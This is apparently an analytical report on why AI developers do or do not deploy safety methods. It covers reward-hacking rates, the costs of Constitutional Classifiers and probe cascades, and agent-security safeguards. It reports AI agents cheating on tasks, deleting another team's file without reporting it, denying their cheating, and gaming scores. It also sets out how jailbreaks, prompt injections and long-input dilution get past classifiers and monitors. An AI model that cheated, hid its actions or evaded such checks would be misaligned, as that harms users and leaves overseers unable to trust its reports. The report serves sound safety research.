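Rates of cheating differ greatly between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. To measure reward hacking, Gray Swan gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines rates from Gray Swan with rates from the same test reported in Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

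| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top show that developers can reduce cheating on tasks like these, but other models have high rates, so harm to customers has not been enough to make every developer do so. Companies with high rates may lack the methods of those with low rates, but this cannot fully explain the differences between Google DeepMind's own models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan dates the two models only six days apart. The company may have spent less effort on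 some models, or the same training may have worked less well on them.

Partial remedies can take very little work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models an instruction increased cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also caught all five frontier models in its cyber tests cheating, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. No known method eliminates the behaviour, so some of the remaining cheating reflects an unsolved problem rather than neglect.

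Cheating can also make a model look better to buyers. Without the extra instructions, the models in Kouremetis's experiment passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks, but they solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models scored up to five times their honest results. A company that stopped its model from cheating could fall in a public ranking even though the model had become more useful. This resembles the sycophancy episode at OpenAI. The commercial hypothesis is therefore more plausible if it refers to improvements that customers can see when choosing a product.

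Moonshot's record does not fit even this version well. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that Moonshot's models were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test. The company had acted on a danger mainly to outsiders but had not fixed a fault that affects its own customers. Still, removing training material is much easier than teaching an agent to be honest about its work.

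### The objection that useful safety work speeds up capabilities

Commercially useful safety research may do more to advance AI capabilities than to protect anyone. Ouyang and colleagues' own results support this objection. They found that training on human feedback made a model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and concluded that, for their customers' tasks, it was a better investment than training larger models. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably count this as a capability advance. Training a model to follow instructions can also make misuse easier. When explicitly prompted to produce toxic text, InstructGPT, the model trained on human feedback, produced much more of it than GPT-3 did.

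The main reply is that safety work protects nobody if developers do not use it. If safer models are noticeably worse at their tasks, customers and companies have a reason to choose less safe ones, so Ouyang and colleagues tried to limit this loss of performance, known as the alignment tax. Using safety methods in real products also exposes faults that researchers can then correct. Ouyang and colleagues added that several proposals for overseeing systems more capable than people rely partly on human feedback.

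The disagreement depends partly on whether companies would soon have developed the same method anyway for commercial reasons. If so, the safety researchers who invented it did little to speed up AI or make it safer. If not, they are responsible for both effects, and the balance between them matters.

That balance differs between methods. InstructGPT greatly improved usefulness and slightly reduced toxicity, so the objection is strong there. It is weaker against Constitutional AI, which made models less harmful at the same level of helpfulness. It does not apply to Moonshot's removal of hacking material, which reduced a capability. But a method like that does not improve the product, so a company needs another reason to adopt it, such as the government scrutiny that Moonshot faced.

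## The price of a safeguard in computing, delay and refusals

Ordinary customers gain little from a classifier that looks for questions about weapons, so a developer has to decide how much computing, delay and refusal of requests it will accept to run one. OpenAI needed computing for InstructGPT's training only once, but a classifier that screens requests needs it every time someone uses the model.

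### Four costs that grow with traffic

Most obviously, the classifier uses computing power, since it has to process the request, the response or both. The check can also delay when text appears on the user's screen. The classifier blocks some harmless requests because they look dangerous. A developer that can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones may block a whole subject, so customers can't use the model for that subject even when their requests are harmless.

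Researchers can easily overlook the computing, delay and refusals that a safeguard adds. A researcher may run a large classifier on a few thousand prompts for very little money, but a developer has to run it on all its traffic. A single user may not notice if a classifier delays the first word by a fifth of a second, but over a million requests the delay adds up to about 56 hours. The more customers work on a subject, the more people lose something when a developer blocks it.

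The effect of scale is clearest for refusals. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.38% of requests blocks 3,800 in every million, compared with 500 at a rate of 0.05%. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts would produce about four false positives at the higher rate and quite possibly none at the lower one. A small test can therefore miss a difference that affects thousands of people a day in a popular product.

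### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented case of a method whose drawbacks first limited its use and were later reduced. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a dangerous subject. The researchers also required a practical safeguard to use a reasonable amount of computing, let text appear without long delays, and rarely block legitimate users.

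The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generated requests and responses on these subjects, and the team used them to train one classifier for requests and another for responses.

Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. To reduce refusals, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects and adjusted the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from a smaller model so that they would need less computing power.

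Researchers tested the improved method with classifiers for chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could be noticeably higher or lower. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a higher false positive rate, about 1.74%.

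Averages over all traffic also don't show that a safeguard most customers barely notice can make a product unreliable for chemists. The chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written for specialists. Among chemistry questions from real users, they blocked 3.4% that the model itself would have answered.

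Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 exchanges. The average input was 19,323 tokens long, because it can include documents and earlier parts of a conversation, while the average response was only 607 tokens. Input therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers processed, and the added cost would differ for a product with shorter conversations.

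The response classifier updates its score after every token, so users can read the text as the model writes it, and the system stops the response if the score gets too high. The researchers chose this design over a more accurate one because it made showing text immediately simpler. In about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the response only after harmful information had appeared. Anthropic also limits delay by running several classifiers at the same time while the conversation continues.

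Sharma and colleagues thought the system could be deployed despite these drawbacks. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Both teams worked at Anthropic and shared several members.

The extra computing, delay and refusals did not prevent deployment altogether. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4, expecting "only moderate compute overhead". The classifiers blocked a narrow class of dangerous information, and some users could get access to the model without them. It is hard to say how much more widely Anthropic would have used a less burdensome system, because its safety framework did not require this level of protection for every model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it, according to Anthropic's *Activating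 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

### How a cascade saves computing

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that judges each response together with the request, which makes disguised exchanges easier to recognise. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the safeguard needed 50% more computation.

To reduce it, the team used a cascade, with a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. The average cost per request is

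expected cost = c₁ + p·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first classifier, c₂ is the cost of the second, and p is the share of requests that the first passes on. In the team's first cascade, both classifiers were language models. The first cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs one unit per request, the cascade costs

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

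This is 57% less than running the second classifier on everything. The first classifier can also be fairly inaccurate, since its false positives lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

In practice, total computation fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier. Most of this reduction came from a newer version of the more compute-intensive classifier and more efficient software, which together would have cut computation by a factor of three even without the cascade's first stage.

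In the formula, the first classifier accounted for 0.33 of the remaining 0.43 units of computing, or 77%, because it had to process every request. Even if the second classifier had used no computing, the team would have saved only the other 23%.

Using an activation probe as the first classifier removes most of this computation. Cunningham and colleagues gave the example of a probe that reads 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers of a model. For each token, it needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations. A small language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

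With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero. The team's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous 0.43. This matches the roughly eightfold saving the researchers reported. For requests that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the language model's, weighting them nearly equally. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

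### What the new system costs

The table shows how the team's four systems compared on Anthropic's traffic. The computing figures take the cost of the first-generation safeguard as 100.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard | Requests refused per million |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, two separate classifiers | 100 | 730 |
| Single classifier for request and response | 150 | 380 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 360 |
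| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 500 |

The 23.7% reported in 2025 is a share of the computing needed to run the protected model, while the new system's 3.5% is a share of the computing needed to run the older safeguard, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1% of the model's computing if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is plausible, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, although the two generations protected different models.

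The size of the drop in refusals depends on which figure is used for the original system. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38% from January 2025. But the first-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on production traffic refused only 0.073%. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and much of the improvement came before the redesign. The probe may have made refusals slightly more common, since the cascade without it refused 0.036%. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did.

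The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It includes every request the system would have refused, including any that were harmful, so the rate for harmless requests may be slightly lower.

These reductions do not seem to have weakened the protection. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, they would have found three or four. This suggests that the new system is at least as robust as the old one. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because the difference could be due to chance.

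Later documents show that Anthropic kept using similar classifiers. It deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. In October 2026 it mentioned three generations of biological weapons classifiers that it had run in production since April. These deployments support the grade "standing use on some products" for Constitutional Classifiers. But it is unclear from the documents whether a probe runs in front of these classifiers, so the cascade with a probe gets only the lowest grade.

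Since June 2026 Anthropic has also used a check that avoids most of the added computing, delay and refusals because it runs after the response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation it has just had. This takes little computing because the system has stored its processing of the conversation and Claude writes only a few more tokens.

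At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. A blocking classifier with the same false positive rate would refuse 10,000 of every million harmless requests. That rate is acceptable for self-assessment because the results help people decide which conversations to review, but by then the user has already received the response.

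### Blocking a whole subject

Anthropic accepted much more disruption when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It judged that the model could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% above because a session can contain many requests. A weaker answer is also less of a nuisance than a refusal.

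The safeguard was a major drawback for biologists and chemists, however, because the older model handled most requests in their fields, as well as many everyday questions about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly began with a very broad classifier. A more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for customers in other fields.

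Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version reduced switches to the older model on biology questions by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for much of their work.

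False positives have not fallen steadily in every area. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that could produce more of them (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking. Its safeguards had fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch but were still more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's. More capable models can therefore bring more delay and refusals even while the classifiers improve.

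The share of affected traffic is also a poor guide to what customers will accept. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less helpful for some work on developing frontier models without telling the user, although users could see when its other safeguards intervened. It estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it reversed the decision within 48 hours, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

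### Whether cost is a reason or an excuse

A company in a competitive market can more easily afford a safeguard that costs little compared with its prices. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At these prices, a million requests of the average length in Sharma and colleagues' sample would cost customers about $224,000. If Anthropic passed on the full cost of a safeguard, an overhead of 23.7% would add about $53,000 and an overhead of 1% would add about $2,200. An extra $53,000 could matter to a large customer comparing two similar models, but $2,200 is small next to ordinary price changes. With Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic cut by 75% the price of reusing text that the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

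Competitors also pay for safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a cascade in which a fast classifier identifies conversations about biology and a second one, which uses more computing, examines them. Google uses probes in Gemini. A developer that adds a similar system is unlikely to have to charge much more than these rivals.

A safeguard raises costs proportionally more for cheap models and small companies. If a classifier adds 1% to the cost of running a large model, the same classifier adds 10% to a model that costs a tenth as much to run. A small company also has fewer customers to share the cost of building and testing the system. Anthropic, for example, offered testers up to $35,000 for a successful attack and needed engineers to connect the classifiers to its products. Testing is becoming cheaper, though. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human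 attack in all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons classifiers, and it took one or two days, while the human competitions had lasted weeks or months.

The prototype refused 44% of traffic, which was clearly a good reason not to deploy it. The improved version's overhead was a weaker reason to limit its use, and Anthropic deployed that version when it thought a model might be dangerous enough. By 2026, computing cost alone was a poor reason for a large developer to have no classifier for the most dangerous weapons questions. The 1% estimate comes from Anthropic and covers only one area of misuse, but even several times that would be much less than the computing cost the company had already accepted in 2025.

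The amount of computing a method needs also depends on how hard a company tries to reduce it. Within roughly a year, a team working on the problem cut the computing needed for Anthropic's safeguard to about one-thirtieth of the original amount. Had the company stopped after the first version, outsiders might have concluded that such classifiers inherently need a lot of computing. A developer that rejects a published method because it needs too much computing makes a stronger case if it can show what it did to reduce that need.

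Judging by Fable 5, companies seem more willing to accept a safeguard's drawbacks when it allows them to release a product. Anthropic considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release without broad restrictions, so the alternative was to postpone the model and the revenue from it. A safeguard has no such advantage when a company would release the model anyway, and even modest drawbacks may be enough to prevent its use.

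Cheaper computing does little to reduce refusals in subjects where harmless and harmful work look alike. For example, vaccine researchers sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and even a perfect reading of their request may not reveal how they intend to use the answer. Anthropic has responded by checking who the user is through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified professionals access to models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

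## Results that do not carry over to real traffic, larger models or real products

A safeguard can be accurate and use little compute in a published test but still fail when a developer runs it, because the test data differ from the data it handles in use, a problem researchers call distribution shift. For example, a detector trained on short questions may have to screen documents as long as several novels. A training method that worked on a small model may also be less effective on a large one.

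### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind developed activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues reported in January 2026 that probes trained on short requests generalised poorly to very long ones. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, so a user can include an entire software project in a request.

The simplest probe averages its token scores, which dilutes a harmful passage in a long input. Suppose the threshold is zero, each token in a harmful passage scores 6, and each harmless token scores −1. For a request with 10 harmful and 10 harmless tokens, the average is

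(10 × 6 − 10 × 1) / 20 = 2.5

and the probe flags the request. If an attacker puts the same 10 harmful tokens into a document with 990 harmless ones, the average is

(10 × 6 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.93

and the probe misses the attack. The harmful passage is the same, but it now makes up 1% of the input instead of half.

A probe that takes the highest token score instead of the average gives both inputs a 6 and flags both. Kramár and colleagues used this idea to build MultiMax, a family of probes that add up several such maxima, each computed with different weights.

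However, taking the maximum can cause false positives on long harmless inputs. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident. A 20-token request has a 0.02% chance of containing such a token, but an input of 900,000 tokens contains nine on average, so the probe will almost certainly flag it. The design the team selected for further tests reduces this problem by averaging scores within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average. In the example, a single token with a score of 6 among nine harmless ones gives an average of −0.3, below the threshold. Ten harmful tokens in a row still average 6. The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token in the window.

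The table compares some of the probes with two language models that the team instructed to do the same job.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, MultiMax with 20 maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe, highest window average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
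| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

A researcher who tested only short attacks would have found the averaging probe somewhat worse than a language model and much cheaper to run, but would not have discovered that the probe missed almost every long attack. The smaller language model, Flash-Lite, also missed more than half of the long attacks, so this weakness is not unique to probes.

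Training the probe on long inputs worked, but it was 22 times as expensive as training only on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips and the team had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe had nearly the same overall error when trained only on short inputs (2.6%, against 2.4% with long inputs, by the weighted measure the team also used to set thresholds).

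A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

Even these tests only approximate real use. The team made its long inputs by surrounding short requests with code from software projects, and placed each attack at the start, at the end or just before the last project. A real attacker could spread a request over many files, and a probe that processes 10 tokens at a time might not detect it.

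Attackers who adapt to the safeguard remained a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories containing the harmful request, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings still informed the use of probes in the public versions of Gemini, so Google evidently did not require probes to resist adaptive attacks before adopting them.

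The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that performed about as well as the team's own. But when the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve attacks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The test counted a missing response as a successful attack, so these prompts scored well. Automated search makes it easy to find high-scoring methods, including some whose scores are a poor guide to how they perform outside the test.

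### From small models to frontier models

Researchers often develop training methods on small models so that they can run many experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) examined whether methods found on small models still work on larger ones. In the study, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, AI agents searched for the methods.

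For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model with two to seven billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

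The measure of success was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. For each failure, they took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap in one test and 10% in another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%.

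The table lists the best result for each failure and the larger model on which the researchers then tried a leading method.

| Alignment failure | Share of gap closed | Model used in the search | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
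| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |

For all ten failures, the methods also improved the small model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gain persisted when the researchers trained the larger model in the same way. The variety of tests mattered, because when the agents optimised for a single test, the resulting method did not generalise.

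The check on larger models is good evidence that the methods do not depend on a quirk of one small model, especially since four of the larger models came from a different developer, but it is weak evidence that they work at frontier scale. The model in the deception check had nine billion parameters, 4.5 times as many as the original, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Frontier models also go through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo the methods' gains, and Chen and colleagues did not test for this.

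In new searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents reduced all ten failures together. This shows that the search procedure works on larger models. But the agents developed these methods on the large models themselves, so the searches did not test whether methods found on small models carry over.

The experiment closest to real practice used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it and tested more than 50 approaches. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's own training also has to prevent other problems.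 The method is graded "tried on a frontier model" because of this experiment.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. A developer would need a method that reduces the failure and leaves the model's general abilities intact, and for three of the seven, no human idea did both.

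The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts per failure, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, the researchers flagged 39 for cheating, and 26 of these were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a better score. Human researchers who try many variants and publish the best one can overstate their results in the same way, without intending to cheat.

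### What agent products use

A method can work on current models and still be missing from the products built on them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins, as of April 2026. The products included coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The survey covered only safeguards that involve a person, even if that person only writes the original request.

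| Safeguard | Papers | Products | Plug-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits: the user restricts which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| User approval: the agent asks before it acts | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies: a person writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labels: the system tracks which data are trustworthy or confidential | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring: the system checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

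In Wang and colleagues' count, written policies account for as many papers as the two unused categories, trust labels and intent anchoring, combined. The count therefore does not support their description of those two categories as the ones academics study most. Papers and products also use written policies differently, which the figures do not show. In most of the papers, developers or security specialists write rules that a separate program enforces. Several products instead let users write instructions in ordinary language and rely on the agent to follow them, so a successful prompt injection can override the instructions.

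In the survey, Wang and colleagues explain the two zeros by arguing that people are a more reliable safeguard than a second AI model. Users' requests are often too vague to check an action against. "Fix this bug", for instance, does not settle whether the agent may change a database. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. Wang and colleagues also say that 21 products arriving at similar designs independently is strong evidence. It is weaker than they suggest, because companies can see and copy each other's products, and asking for permission is an old and familiar design.

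The survey's appendix gives other possible explanations. Trust labels might take too much effort, but companies had not adopted the less demanding versions either. Users may not think of a data source as trustworthy or untrustworthy, even though they can judge whether an action is risky. Intent anchoring takes no effort from users, but they cannot see it working, so it may be hard to sell. When it wrongly blocks something, the user may not understand why. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has tested these last two explanations.

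Some of the apparent gap may also come from the survey's method. It relied on public documents, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that products may contain undisclosed safeguards. Checks that run in the background are especially easy to miss. The survey also left out labels that users cannot see, which Salesforce uses inside its agent platform. The research was also very new. The oldest of the 13 papers on the two unused categories appeared in September 2024, and one appeared only a month before the survey's cut-off.

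### Changes since the survey

The zero for intent anchoring was already doubtful in April 2026. On 24 March, Anthropic had launched auto mode for Claude Code, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the classifier "decides whether the action matches what you asked for", which closely matches the survey's description of intent anchoring.

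OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in late April. A separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, taking the user's intent into account (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Auto-review is optional, and OpenAI's documentation lists the user as the default reviewer. Auto mode, by contrast, became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

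Trust labels have also reached products, though only as experiments. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES, an optional part of its Agent Framework. For example, an agent might read a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to copy a private file into a public comment. FIDES labels the report untrusted and the file private. Anything the agent derives from them inherits the stricter labels, so FIDES blocks the comment even if the model follows the hidden instruction. However, a data source counts as trusted if the developer forgets to label it, and one untrusted item normally makes the rest of the session untrusted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent.

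All four products were in the survey, so each of the two categories now appears in two of the 21 products instead of none. Only FIDES clearly comes from one of the surveyed papers, and some of that paper's authors worked on the product version. Anthropic and OpenAI may have developed their checks independently, which would mean their products adopted the idea without using the published methods.

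The new features also suggest that intent anchoring is easier to sell than the survey assumed, because both companies presented it mainly as a way to avoid interruptions. In Auto-review mode, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve actions themselves.

Anthropic's own data weaken the claim that people are the more reliable safeguard. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already handled 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the gap is large, and in ordinary use people approve 97% of Claude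 Code's requests.

The classifier's design partly addresses the risk that an attacker could fool it too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Hidden instructions in a file or web page therefore do not reach it directly, and the agent cannot argue for a bad decision. Such checks are still not secure, since attackers in OpenAI's tests misled Auto-review into approving some commands.

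Distribution shift affects these features as well. In an early test, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at Anthropic, where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, and 17% of 52 is only about nine cases, so the true difference is uncertain. Anthropic had few real examples because it could collect one only when an agent attempted something dangerous and someone noticed. OpenAI measured Auto-review's safety largely on artificial cases because its internal traffic also contained too few dangerous actions.

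## Why mathematical guarantees are absent from language model safeguards

A safeguard that passes every test can still fail against an attack that the testers did not try. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a stated size can alter a model's output class, so it covers untried attacks within that size too. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which attackers can fool by altering pixels too slightly for people to notice. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a long cycle in which researchers published defences and others broke them with new attacks. A proof would end this cycle for all changes within the stated size.

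The public evidence suggests that no language model product has a safeguard with such a proof. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the safety claims for classifiers that screen language models, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, rest entirely on red-teaming, and that no earlier work had formally verified whether such a classifier enforces its written rules. A year earlier, Cullen and colleagues had described certification research as still far from practical use. This evidence does not rule out adoption, because neither team surveyed system cards and a company could run a certified safeguard without announcing it.

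### Propagating bounds and voting on noisy copies

Bound propagation is one way to obtain a guarantee. It calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs a network could produce if its input changed by a limited amount. If every output in that range belongs to the same class, the network is certified for that input.

Bound propagation often calculates ranges that are wider than the true ones. Suppose an input x is 1 and an attacker can change it by at most 0.1. One unit of the network computes 2x − 1 and another computes 3 − 2x, so both results lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next unit adds them, the calculated range is 1.6 to 2.4. The true sum is always 2, because any increase in one result lowers the other by the same amount, but simple bound propagation keeps only the two ranges. If the decision threshold were 1.8, the method could not certify that the decision stays the same, because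 the calculated range includes values on both sides of the threshold. More elaborate versions track some of the connections between results, but they need more computation. In a deep network, the errors accumulate until the range is too wide to prove anything. The method also needs a lot of memory, special training and a suitable network design.

Randomized smoothing avoids these calculations because it treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much. The certified radius is

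r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower estimate of the winning class's share of the votes, and pB is an upper estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this gives

r = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input. In a colour image with values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover it. An attacker who spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 image can change each by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. More noise would give a larger radius for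 the same vote, but would make the image harder to classify.

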